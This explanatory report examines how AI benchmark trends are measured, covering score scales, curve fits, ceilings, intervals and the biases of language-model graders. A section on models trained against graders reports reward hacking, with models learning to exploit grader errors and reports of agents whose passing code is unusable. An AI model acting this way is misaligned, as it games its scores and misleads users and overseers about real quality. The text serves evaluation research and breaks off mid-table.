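The teamwork benchmark has results for six models at two reasoning settings. High effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7, and it raised the cost of the evaluation by as much as 4.8 times. Gemini 4 Argon set the record of 82.2 at high effort, but scored 76.6 at its default setting. gpt-oss-120b, at the other end of the trend, ran only at its default. So 5.6 points of the 63.1-point rise between the two models come from the change in reasoning setting.

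Running every model at its default settings is simple, but developers choose those settings and may change them from one generation to the next. The resulting rate describes the improvement an ordinary user gets, including any gains from extra computing that developers provide. Researchers need matched computing budgets to measure how much the models themselves have improved.

### What a point is worth

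A fitted rate in points a year treats every point on the scale as the same amount of improvement. Rubrics seldom guarantee this.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used a scale whose levels show the difficulty. They turned more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations into about 12,000 concrete assignments. Five of 41 language models completed each assignment. People with experience of the job gave over 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, judging how a manager would see the result. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the work is not useful, 4 to 6 that it is useful after editing, and 7 that it is just good enough to use as is. An 8 means the work matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

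Work that improves from a rating of 2 to 3 is still useless to the manager, while work that improves from 6 to 7 no longer needs editing. Averaging the ratings gives both improvements equal weight. Someone who cares about automation would value the second much more, but someone who wants to know how much the model has learned might not.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that benchmark scores are interval scales of benchmark performance but only ordinal scales of ability. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, as finishing places in a race do. On an *interval* scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30. Any statement about speed, acceleration or slowdown needs an interval scale. A model that scores higher on a benchmark is probably better, but the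 score alone doesn't show by how much.

The five-model example shows what this does to a rate. Suppose that clients accept a model's memos without changes at the following rates:

| Release date (years) | Mean rating | Memos accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 80% |

The rating rises at a constant one point a year, while acceptance doubles every six months. Both columns put the models in the same order and show a trend in the same direction, but a rate or acceleration measured in one does not apply to the other.

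The conversion doesn't change the models' order here because it applies to each model's average. Converting individual answers first can change the order. For example, a model with answers scored 2 and 10 averages 6.0, and a model with answers scored 5 and 6 averages 5.5. If an answer needs at least 5 to pass, the first model passes half the time and the second always passes, so the second model ranks higher.

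According to Epoch AI, absolute slopes on its index are meaningless, but relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. Absolute slopes depend on the scale, which Epoch sets by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch had fixed them at 130 and 170, the rate for later models would be about 28 points a year instead of 14, and the rate for earlier models would be about 12 instead of 6. The later models would still be improving a little over twice as fast as the earlier ones.

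Changing the unit leaves that ratio the same, but changing the spacing of the scale can alter it. In the table above, the rating rises by one point each year, so its pace is constant. Acceptance rises by 15 percentage points in the first year and 60 in the second, so its pace quadruples. Epoch's ratio is informative only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of ability near 130 as near 155. Epoch intends the index to be linear in this sense, but adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with it.

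The essay disputes that the spacing is real. Epoch obtains it from a formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of capability, and moving from 50% to 88% takes two. These distances depend on the choice of curve, and other S-shaped curves may fit the same data about as well but would space the models differently. According to the essay, this would mostly change the details, not the broad picture. A larger concern in the essay is that newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply than older ones, which could produce part of the apparent acceleration of 2024.

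A trend study with a fixed rubric avoids that second problem because every model does the same tasks. It still has the spacing problem, arguably in a worse form than Epoch's, because nobody has tried to make the step from 3 to 4 on most rubrics equal to the step from 8 to 9. Comparing two slopes is reasonable when both groups of models score in the same part of the scale, but much riskier when the earlier models score around 4 and the later ones around 8.

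Mertens and colleagues use a more practical unit. They count the share of answers rated 7 or higher, meaning a manager could use the work without edits, so the rate is in percentage points. This doesn't measure ability in any deep sense either, but readers understand percentage points. A report still has to state the threshold, because the share depends on it. Across all the models, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8 and 27.0% at least 9.

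### A line, a logistic curve or a doubling time

A straight line is the simplest description of a trend and often a good one over a short period, but a rising line eventually exceeds 100%, the maximum possible success rate. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, in which the *log-odds* rise at a constant rate. If p is the success rate, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.

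Mertens and colleagues fitted this model to the ratings of the best models in each period, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025:

log-odds of success = α + δ × release date + β × log₁₀(task length)

On tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% to 70% over those five quarters. A straight line and a logistic curve fitted through these two rounded figures give similar values at first, then diverge.

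| Years after the second quarter of 2024 | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 4 | 92% | 86% |
| 5.75 | 106% | 92% |

In the last row, early 2030, the straight line has passed 100%, which makes no sense. The full model gives 88% to 97% for 2030, depending on task length. Data from five quarters can hardly show which is right, because the two curves are nearly the same over that range. The forecast therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on the assumption that progress continues at the same pace. Mertens and colleagues make the same point about the far end of their curve, though a second formula they tried gave similar results.

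Their model also gives a doubling time, which is how long it takes until newer AI models succeed as often on tasks twice as long. This is 2.7 months, or more than a twentyfold increase in task length every year. The same fit gives a rise in success rates of 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures describe the same ratings, although the doubling time makes progress sound much faster.

The gap comes from β, which is about −0.27 in this study. A task that takes ten times as long lowers the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points at the average, so the curve of success against task length is almost flat. A small rise in success at every length then matches a huge step along the curve. To keep the log-odds constant while task length doubles, release date has to advance by

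doubling time = 0.301 × |β| / δ

where 0.301 is log₁₀ 2. The published figures imply a δ of about 0.36 a year, and 0.301 × 0.27 / 0.36 is 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their model to earlier data from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks. There β was −1.08. With that β and the same δ, the doubling time would be about 11 months, even though the log-odds of success on each task would rise just as fast as before.

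If the curve were completely flat, a negligible improvement would give a doubling time close to zero. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the yearly change in success rates. A doubling time is useful when success falls steeply as tasks get longer, because "tasks of up to two hours" then describes fairly well what a model can do. When success falls gently, no task length marks a clear limit. In this study the best models reached 60% success on tasks of an hour and a half by mid-2024, but even at the end of the study period they reached 80% only on tasks of five minutes or less.

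Raising the required score from 7 to 8 to 9 makes progress look faster by one measure and slower by another. The doubling time falls from 2.7 months to 2.4 and then 1.6, but the time to halve the failure rate rises from 2.2–2.8 years to 2.3–3.1 and then 3.2–4.5. Mertens and colleagues' description of progress as faster at the higher standards therefore holds only for the doubling time. Anyone claiming that models improve faster on demanding work than on easy work needs to name both the measure and the rubric.

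### When models reach the top of the scale

A rubric with a maximum score can't measure improvement in answers that already have that score, so the average flattens well before it gets near the maximum.

Suppose five new models come out six months apart, and their true quality rises by one point a year from 8.0 to 10.0. Half of each model's answers are 1.5 points better than its average and half are 1.5 points worse, but the scale stops at 10.

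| True average | Better answers score | Worse answers score | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 8.5 | 10 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 9.0 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 10.0 | 10 | 8.5 | 9.25 |

After the second model, measured progress drops to half a point a year. The slope through all five models is 0.6 instead of 1.0. Although the models' actual progress never slowed, a chart of the averages would show a slowdown starting at 8.5, with what looks like plenty of room left on the scale.

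Some dimensions of a rubric can reach their maximum score before others. The overall teamwork score is the average of eight dimensions, and in two of them, resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, the leading models already pass at least 93% of the tests. If the other six dimensions rise by 8 points a year and these two cannot rise further, the average rises by only 6 points a year.

Researchers can tell a real slowdown from a ceiling on the scale by looking at the spread of scores as well as the average. If a growing share of answers gets the top score while the rest keep improving at the old pace, the ceiling is probably causing the apparent slowdown. Harder tasks help if they are in the set from the beginning or if researchers also run the old models on them. Dropping the easy tasks afterward is a poor substitute, because keeping the tasks on which the newest models still do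 badly also selects those models' unlucky results, which makes the recent end of the trend too low.

METR's time horizons show a different symptom. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, rather than averaging scores, and reads off the 50% point. None of its roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the curve for a very strong model. In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on choices in the analysis, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, changed the most.

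The standard estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other models' estimates changed by 5% to 10%. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which pushed its 50% point toward longer tasks.

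A ceiling flattens an average but makes an extrapolated figure unstable, and in METR's case most of the alternatives gave a lower number. Both problems are worst for the newest model, which also has the most influence on the slope.

### What the interval covers

A published rate often comes with an interval, such as "between 0.8 and 1.2 points a year". The interval covers only the sources of chance variation that the researchers included in the calculation. Possible sources are how well a model happened to answer that day, which tasks the researchers picked, and which models they tested.

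More answers reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the last. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation s, and the answers of each model vary with a standard deviation a, the standard error of the slope from n answers per model is approximately

√[(s² + a²/n) / Σ (t − mean t)²]

As n grows, a²/n shrinks toward zero while s² stays constant. We can illustrate this with s = 0.4 rating points and a = 1.5, ignoring the choice of tasks.

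| Panel | Answers per model | Standard error from answers alone | Standard error with scatter between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models over 2 years | 100 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 5 models over 2 years | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 20 models over 2 years | 100 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 5 models over 4 years | 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers barely improves the actual precision of the fitted rate, even though an interval based on the answers alone becomes ten times narrower. Doubling the time span with the same five models improves precision slightly more than quadrupling the number of models.

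Mertens and colleagues report 90% intervals that account for workers rating several answers each. With more than 60,000 ratings, such intervals are fairly narrow. But they don't account for the choice of models, and every rating of a given model has the same release date, so the rate is less certain than one would expect from the number of ratings. The researchers did try other definitions of the leading models and found qualitatively similar results.

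Epoch calculates the interval on its rate by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of its index, which captures the uncertainty in the models' scores. The band around its forecast also includes the scatter of models around the line. For a record-setting model on 1 January 2027, the band runs from 166.2 to 176.4, a width of about nine months' progress at the current rate.

METR resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks within the groups, then attempts at each task. It considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. But it resamples separately for each model, which suits estimates for single models better than estimates of a trend. When all the models face the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises their scores together and barely changes the slope, but a set that suits only the newer models does change it. To capture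 both effects, researchers should draw one random selection of tasks, apply it to every model, refit the line and repeat. They can add the uncertainty from the choice of models by resampling the models as well or, when there are too few for that, by publishing the slope with each model left out in turn.

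## How graders err, and which errors differ between models

*Grader bias* is the average gap between the grader's score and the human score for the same answers. A grader with a bias of +0.5 on a ten-point scale gives answers half a point more than people do, on average. If the gap is the same for every model, the trend line is half a point too high but its slope is correct. If the gap is wider for newer models, part of the measured progress comes from the grader's bias.

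The bias for one model, m, has several parts:

biasₘ = a + (c − 1)(Qₘ − mean Q) + Σ bₖFₘₖ

Here Qₘ is the average human score for the model's answers, and mean Q is the average over the whole panel. The constant a is the grader's *severity*, the amount it adds to or subtracts from every model's score. The factor c describes *compression*. When people score two models one point apart, the grader scores them c points apart, so a c below 1 means that it shrinks the gaps between models. Each F is a feature that people give little or no credit for, such as formatting or belonging to the grader's own model family, and b is the amount the grader adds for it. The formula omits random errors in single scores because they mostly average out over many answers.

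Severity is the only part of the grader's error that is the same for all models. In the earlier five-model example, only the newest model formats its answers, and people rate the oldest model 4.0 and the newest 6.0. A grader with a severity of −0.4, a compression factor of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.3 points for formatted answers gives them 3.8 and 5.7. The measured gain of 1.9 points is close to the true 2.0 only because the formatting bonus happens to offset most of the compression.

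Human scores are the standard here, but people have biases too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told some of their 162 participants that the model they would use was better than it was, and told others that it was worse. Those who expected a better model rated it more highly, and the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close after three tasks. The quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 graded, did not depend on the description. Participants gave general impressions rather than scores for single answers, but the result is a good reason to hide model names from human raters as well as from graders.

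### Severity

Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) show how much graders can differ in severity in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*. At the company Dialpad, they ran 17 models through 500 simulated customer-support conversations. Five language models then graded the same transcripts without being told which model had produced them. A conversation passed only if it reached a suitable ending, contained no invented actions, broke none of the mechanical rules, and scored at least 4 out of 5 both for following the company's workflow and for respecting its limits on what an agent may do.

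The table gives the pass rates of four of the models, in percent, with each grader.

| Model graded | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.8 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.4 came first with every grader, but it passed about a third of the conversations when GPT-5.5 graded them and well over half when Gemma did. On single conversations, agreement between two graders averaged 0.524 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

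The pass mark probably magnifies the differences between graders. If one grader gives a conversation 4 for workflow and another gives it 3, they differ by only one point on one dimension, but the conversation passes with one and fails with the other.

The gap between the two graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, is 24.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. The gaps can differ this much even if the graders treat both models the same way, because a weak model fails most conversations by a wide margin, so a slightly more lenient grader passes only a few more of them. In log-odds, the gap is between about 1.0 and 1.5 for 15 of the 17 models, and about 2 for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

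Severity that is nearly constant in one unit can therefore vary a lot in another, so researchers who want to know whether it is harmless have to check it in the unit of their trend. The Dialpad results compare language models only with one another, so they show how much graders can differ but not which is closest to human judgment.

### Compression

A grader that is unsure about an answer can reduce its average error by staying near the middle of the scale. Suppose that reading an answer gives the grader an impression equal to the true quality plus a random error. If both are normally distributed, the score with the smallest expected squared error is

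score = mean + r × (impression − mean), where r = σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))

If the standard deviation is 2 points for quality and 1 point for the error, r is 4/5, or 0.8. With a mean of 5, two models whose true averages are 4 and 6 get average scores of 4.2 and 5.8. If the error varies as much as quality does, r falls to 0.5 and the models get 4.5 and 5.5. Each score is still the best estimate for that answer, but the gap between the models is half its true size. Nobody knows whether language models score answers this way, but tuning a grader for a small average error encourages it.

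By this account, a grader that can check an answer precisely should compress scores only slightly. Lin's exam experiment fits this prediction, since graders without the official answers gave scores that bunched together, except where they could work out the answers themselves.

Closely bunched scores don't prove compression, however. In the customer-support tests, the average scores of the 17 models ranged from 1.38 to 3.51 for following the workflow, but only from 3.44 to 4.68 for respecting the limits. The graders may have scored weak answers too high on the second measure, or even weak models may break few rules. People would have to rate answers from both weak and strong models to tell which explanation is right.

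Some common checks on graders can't detect compression. One example is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which tests how well models judge arguments. Anthropic describes it as 560 texts that take a position, with 1,461 arguments against them, nearly all rated by the same researcher. Epoch AI reports each model's result as the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Adding a constant to every rating, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change this correlation. If the experts gave four arguments 2, 4, 6 and 8, a model that gave them 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 would score 100, even though it had shrunk every difference to a quarter of its size. A high LMCA score is therefore evidence that a model can order arguments well, but not that it would measure a rate correctly.

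### Length and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five graders on pairs of answers that an unbiased grader should call a tie. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one had markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader picked the formatted or longer answer minus the share in which it picked the plain or shorter one.

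| Grader | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If a grader never declared a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean that it chose the formatted answer 88% of the time.

Most of the graders rewarded formatting more than human preference would justify. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap for most of the graders is too large for that to explain.

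Three of the five graders rewarded padding, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was truncated and missing content, all five chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases, so they can therefore detect when extra length is useful. If newer models write longer answers because they cover more, their higher scores reflect real progress, and correcting for length alone would remove it.

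These graders are a few generations old, and all of them compared answers in pairs. When two answers have the same content, a grader can only choose between them by their formatting, so formatting could have a much smaller effect on scores for single answers. The effect probably isn't zero, since emojis and formatting also changed single-answer scores in the CARE experiments.

Formatting affects a trend only if models of different ages format differently. If the grader adds 0.5 points to each formatted answer, and the share of formatted answers rises from 20% for the oldest model to 90% for the newest, the newest model gains an average of 0.35 points over the oldest from formatting alone. Researchers can measure this share with a simple program before grading. They can also convert every answer to plain text, although this removes some tables and headings that helped the reader.

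Grader bias also depends on the kind of rubric. When the graders in Lin's experiment had official answers to compare against, they didn't favor longer answers or their own work. Checking for one particular figure or fact leaves less room for anything else to affect the grade, but critiques and research reports rarely come with an official answer.

### A preference for the grader's own family

A grader may favor related models because their writing resembles its own, and it may rate familiar writing as clearer or more convincing. It may also favor them because it shares their mistakes. If the grader and the graded model both learned the same false claim, the grader will mark the claim as correct. An answer key removes much of the problem of shared mistakes because the grader can check answers against the key instead of relying on what it learned.

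The customer-support results contain a possible example, since GPT-5 was both a grader and one of the graded models. For 15 of the 17 models, the pass rate with GPT-5 as grader was at most 3.2 points higher than with GPT-5.5. For GPT-5 it was 9.6 points higher, and for GPT-5 mini it was 5.8 points higher. The rise in pass rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 also depended on the grader. It was 14.0 points with GPT-5 as grader and 20.0 to 23.0 points with the other four. The rise with GPT-5 as grader was also the smallest in log-odds, so how strict GPT-5 is overall doesn't explain the difference.

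This is one model in one benchmark, and part of the pattern could also arise because GPT-5.5 graded the smaller GPT-5 models unusually harshly, which makes GPT-5 look more generous by comparison. But the example shows that family preference doesn't always exaggerate progress. A grader that favors its own generation makes progress look slower if it is as old as the early models in the panel, and faster if it is as new as the latest ones.

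Studies disagree on whether graders favor answers from their own model or model family. The graders in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* clearly favored their own answers. But when Soumik's five graders compared 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers, they did not consistently prefer answers from their own family. Soumik also cites work by Yang and colleagues, who found no strong correlation between a grader's capability and its self-preference. If that holds generally, researchers can't avoid self-preference by choosing a more capable grader.

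A routine comparison with human scores can miss a grader's preference for one model family. In the study of users' expectations, GPT-5 graded work that participants produced with three GPT and three Claude models. Morabito and colleagues checked a subset against human raters and found that the grader's scores correlated with people's about as well as people's did with one another. This supports using the grader to rank pieces of work, but correlation is a weak test for favoritism. If human scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, and a grader matched them exactly except for adding 0.3 points to the half of the answers that came from one family, the correlation would still be about 0.99. Researchers should instead calculate the average gap between grader and human scores separately for each family, and for older and newer models within it.

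### Answers that are too hard to judge

A grader with no bias toward any model family or formatting style can still lack the ability to evaluate an answer well enough to score it. The resulting errors depend on the quality of the answer, so they can easily differ between old and new models.

Suppose an older model makes four obvious errors in a report and a newer one makes two subtle errors. If the grader catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, it finds 3.6 errors on average in the older report and 0.6 in the newer. The measured drop is three errors, but the true drop is two, so progress looks 50% larger than it was. The grader can also make progress look too small if it fails to recognize a good argument in the newer report and scores that report too low. It is hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

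*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests models on a task close to grading strong open-ended answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The 19 models tested agreed with the first researcher about 41% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With only 92 pairs, guessing will often produce anything from 40% to 60%, and only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did narrowly better than chance.

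Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It made a similar gain, from 46% to 58%, when it scored one proposal at a time, which is how a trend study would normally use it. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the failures to particular habits. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and graders were instructed not to focus on how well it answered. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they had relied on the quality of the answer anyway in 42% of cases. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but only 18 pairs shared a question.

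The models' stated probabilities also changed by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. But in Soumik's tests, the order of two identical answers made almost no difference, with a bias of at most 0.04. Perhaps a grader can easily recognize that identical answers deserve a tie, but relies on order when the answers differ in ways it can't evaluate. Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of order, but wouldn't help the grader evaluate those differences.

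Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and the benchmark's filters removed doubtful cases. Agreement on pairs from the same question was 68% when the researcher was confident and saw any difference in score, and 83% when the difference was at least two points. People also find it hard to separate answers of similar quality. A model that does badly on *TASTE* may be failing to predict these researchers' tastes, which isn't quite the same as failing to recognize good research.

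METR has tested a task closer to grading critiques. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's evaluations of public models on skills that matter for AI research. One task was to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. The summary gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

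In another task, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verdicts show improvement but not its rate. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

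Language-model graders can do well on some tasks that call for judgment. In its experiments, RAND found several cases where a grader with a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, for less than a thousandth of the time and money. On student essays, a language-model grader may be a reasonable replacement for the people who would otherwise do the grading, but the evidence from research proposals and philosophical arguments is much less encouraging.

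### Errors that capable graders share

A panel of graders from different developers can reduce only the errors that the graders don't share. Averaging the bias scores of Soumik's five graders shows roughly which errors those are. The average preference for longer answers is 0.18, well below that of the three graders that favored longer answers, because Claude and GPT-4o lower the average. The average preference for formatting is 0.53, higher than the individual scores of two of the five graders. Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's models all have this preference, so combining them doesn't remove it.

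Capable models probably resemble each other because they learn from much of the same text and developers train them toward similar ideas of a good answer. The *TASTE* results also suggest a resemblance, since nearly all of the leading models, from eight developers, performed about as well as chance. Poor results alone don't prove that the models make the same mistakes, because unrelated guesses would also give about 50%. But if the models share a tendency, such as relying too heavily on the question, it will make their verdicts agree whether or not they are correct.

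Shared errors also make a second grader less useful as a check. Two graders that each miss 20% of false claims will together miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same claims. Adding a third grader that also misses those claims doesn't help. Soumik cites research by Ma and colleagues in which adding perspectives made some biases worse.

### Models trained against graders

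Some models happen to write in ways that a grader overrates, but training can also produce such answers reliably, and perhaps deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. For essays or advice, a developer can use a language model's scores as the reward, and the model then learns whatever raises those scores, including features that people don't value.

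A simplified calculation shows how the score can outrun the quality. Let each score be the true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed, and let training favor the answers with the highest scores. Of every point that the average score gains from this selection, the part that is real quality is

σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))

If the quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1 point and the grader's errors have one of 0.5, then real improvement accounts for 0.8 of each additional point in score. Later in training, the answers may have become more alike in quality. If the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.5 while that of the errors is unchanged, real improvement accounts for only half of each additional point. Actual training is more complicated than one round of selection, but the same thing can happen whenever exploiting the grader's errors is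 easier than writing better answers.

How much training against a grader biases a trend depends on which grader measures the trend. A grader with the same errors as the training grader will count the whole score gain, while people, or a grader with unrelated errors, will count only the real improvement. Capable graders share some errors, so measuring with a different developer's model only partly removes the bias. If developers rely more on this kind of training over time, the bias will be largest for the newest models.

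There is little direct evidence that this has happened. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a parallel in programming. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that couldn't be used as it was because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice. But the scores came from software tests, not a language model, and the study covered only one generation of agents, so it can't show whether the overestimate is growing.

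According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what this means. The employees' tasks may simply be harder.

The evidence on language-model graders is mostly opinion. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression of one model, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained it.

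A developer could test the idea directly by saving a model before and after training it against a grader, then having both people and graders score the two versions' answers. If the grader score rises by 1.0 point and the human score by 0.6, the training has added 0.4 points of bias. Outside researchers usually have only the finished models, so they could see a widening gap between human and grader scores but not whether training against graders caused it.

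## How grader error changes the fitted rate

In a trend study, the gaps between grader and human scores occur across a panel of models, and their effect on the slope can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The grader's slope and the human slope

Suppose that people and a grader score the same answers from every model in a panel. For model m, let Hₘ be the average human score, Gₘ the average grader score and Bₘ = Gₘ − Hₘ the grader's bias. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the models' scores:

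slope = Σ wₘ × scoreₘ

The weight wₘ is the amount by which the slope changes when model m's score rises by one point. It depends only on the release dates, and in the five-model example the weights are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Because Gₘ = Hₘ + Bₘ and the weights are the same for all three quantities,

grader's fitted rate = human fitted rate + bias trend

The *bias trend* is the fitted change in grader bias per year of release date. The equation holds exactly, even if progress was uneven or the errors follow a pattern, as long as both slopes come from straight-line fits to the same models and dates. If people rated only the newer half of a panel, the difference between the two slopes would also reflect the choice of models.

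Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, prove this for any linear regression that uses a language model's labels as the outcome, and trace the result to Bound and colleagues (1994). They add that an accurate model can still give a biased slope, because the bias depends on whether the model's errors vary with the explanatory variable.

In the five-model example, suppose the grader's average for each model is within 0.5 points of the human average. If it is 0.5 too low for the two oldest models and 0.5 too high for the two newest, the bias trend is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6 points a year. The opposite pattern gives −0.6, so if the true rate is 1.0 points a year, the fitted rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Spreading the five models over four years instead of two would halve the largest possible error, but adding more models within the same two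 years would not reduce it.

The errors can also average to zero and still change the slope. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give an example in which a language model stands in for survey participants. Its answers are slightly too high for one political group and too low by the same amount for the other. The overall average is correct, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by twice that amount. They also cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

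Comparing graders can reveal bias even without human ratings. The human slope is the same whichever grader researchers use, so any difference between two graders' slopes is a difference between their bias trends. At least one of the slopes must then be wrong, though matching slopes could both be wrong by the same amount. Ludwig and colleagues had four OpenAI models label the topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using various prompts, and related the labels to facts about each bill's sponsor, such as party. The estimates changed considerably with the model and the prompt, and because the bills and sponsors stayed the same, the variation came entirely from the labels.

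### Offset, compression and drift

Researchers can describe many graders reasonably well with three numbers:

grader score = a + b × human score + g × release date

The grader's slope is then

grader's fitted rate = b × human fitted rate + g

The offset a changes the date on which the line reaches a given score but not its slope. The compression factor b was written c in the earlier formula for bias.

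The last term, g, is drift, which is how many points the grader's score rises per year of release date for answers that people would score equally. Drift can occur even if the grader never changes and isn't given the release dates, because the models' answers change in ways that raise its scores but not people's. In the earlier formatting example, the newest model gained 0.35 points over the oldest. If their releases are two years apart, g is 0.175 points a year.

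Compression affects the fitted rate only when the models' real performance changes. If the models don't improve, a grader with b = 0.6 and no drift gives a flat line. As long as b is positive, compression alone can't turn progress into decline. Drift can change the fitted rate even without real progress, so it can make a flat trend appear to rise or a rising trend appear to fall.

The two errors can also cancel out for a while. If b is 0.8 and g is 0.2, a human rate of 1.0 gives a grader rate of 1.0, and a comparison with human scores shows no error in the slope. If progress then slows to a human rate of 0.5, the grader rate is 0.6. Researchers who checked the slope during the faster period would have no reason to expect this error.

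### Four graders and the same five models

The table applies four hypothetical graders to the five-model example. Grader A adds 1.5 points to every score. Grader B multiplies the human score by 0.6 and adds 1.6. Grader C adds 0.4 points for each year later a model was released. Grader D matches the human scores, except that no model's average can exceed 5.5.

| Release date (years) | Human | A | B | C | D |
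|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
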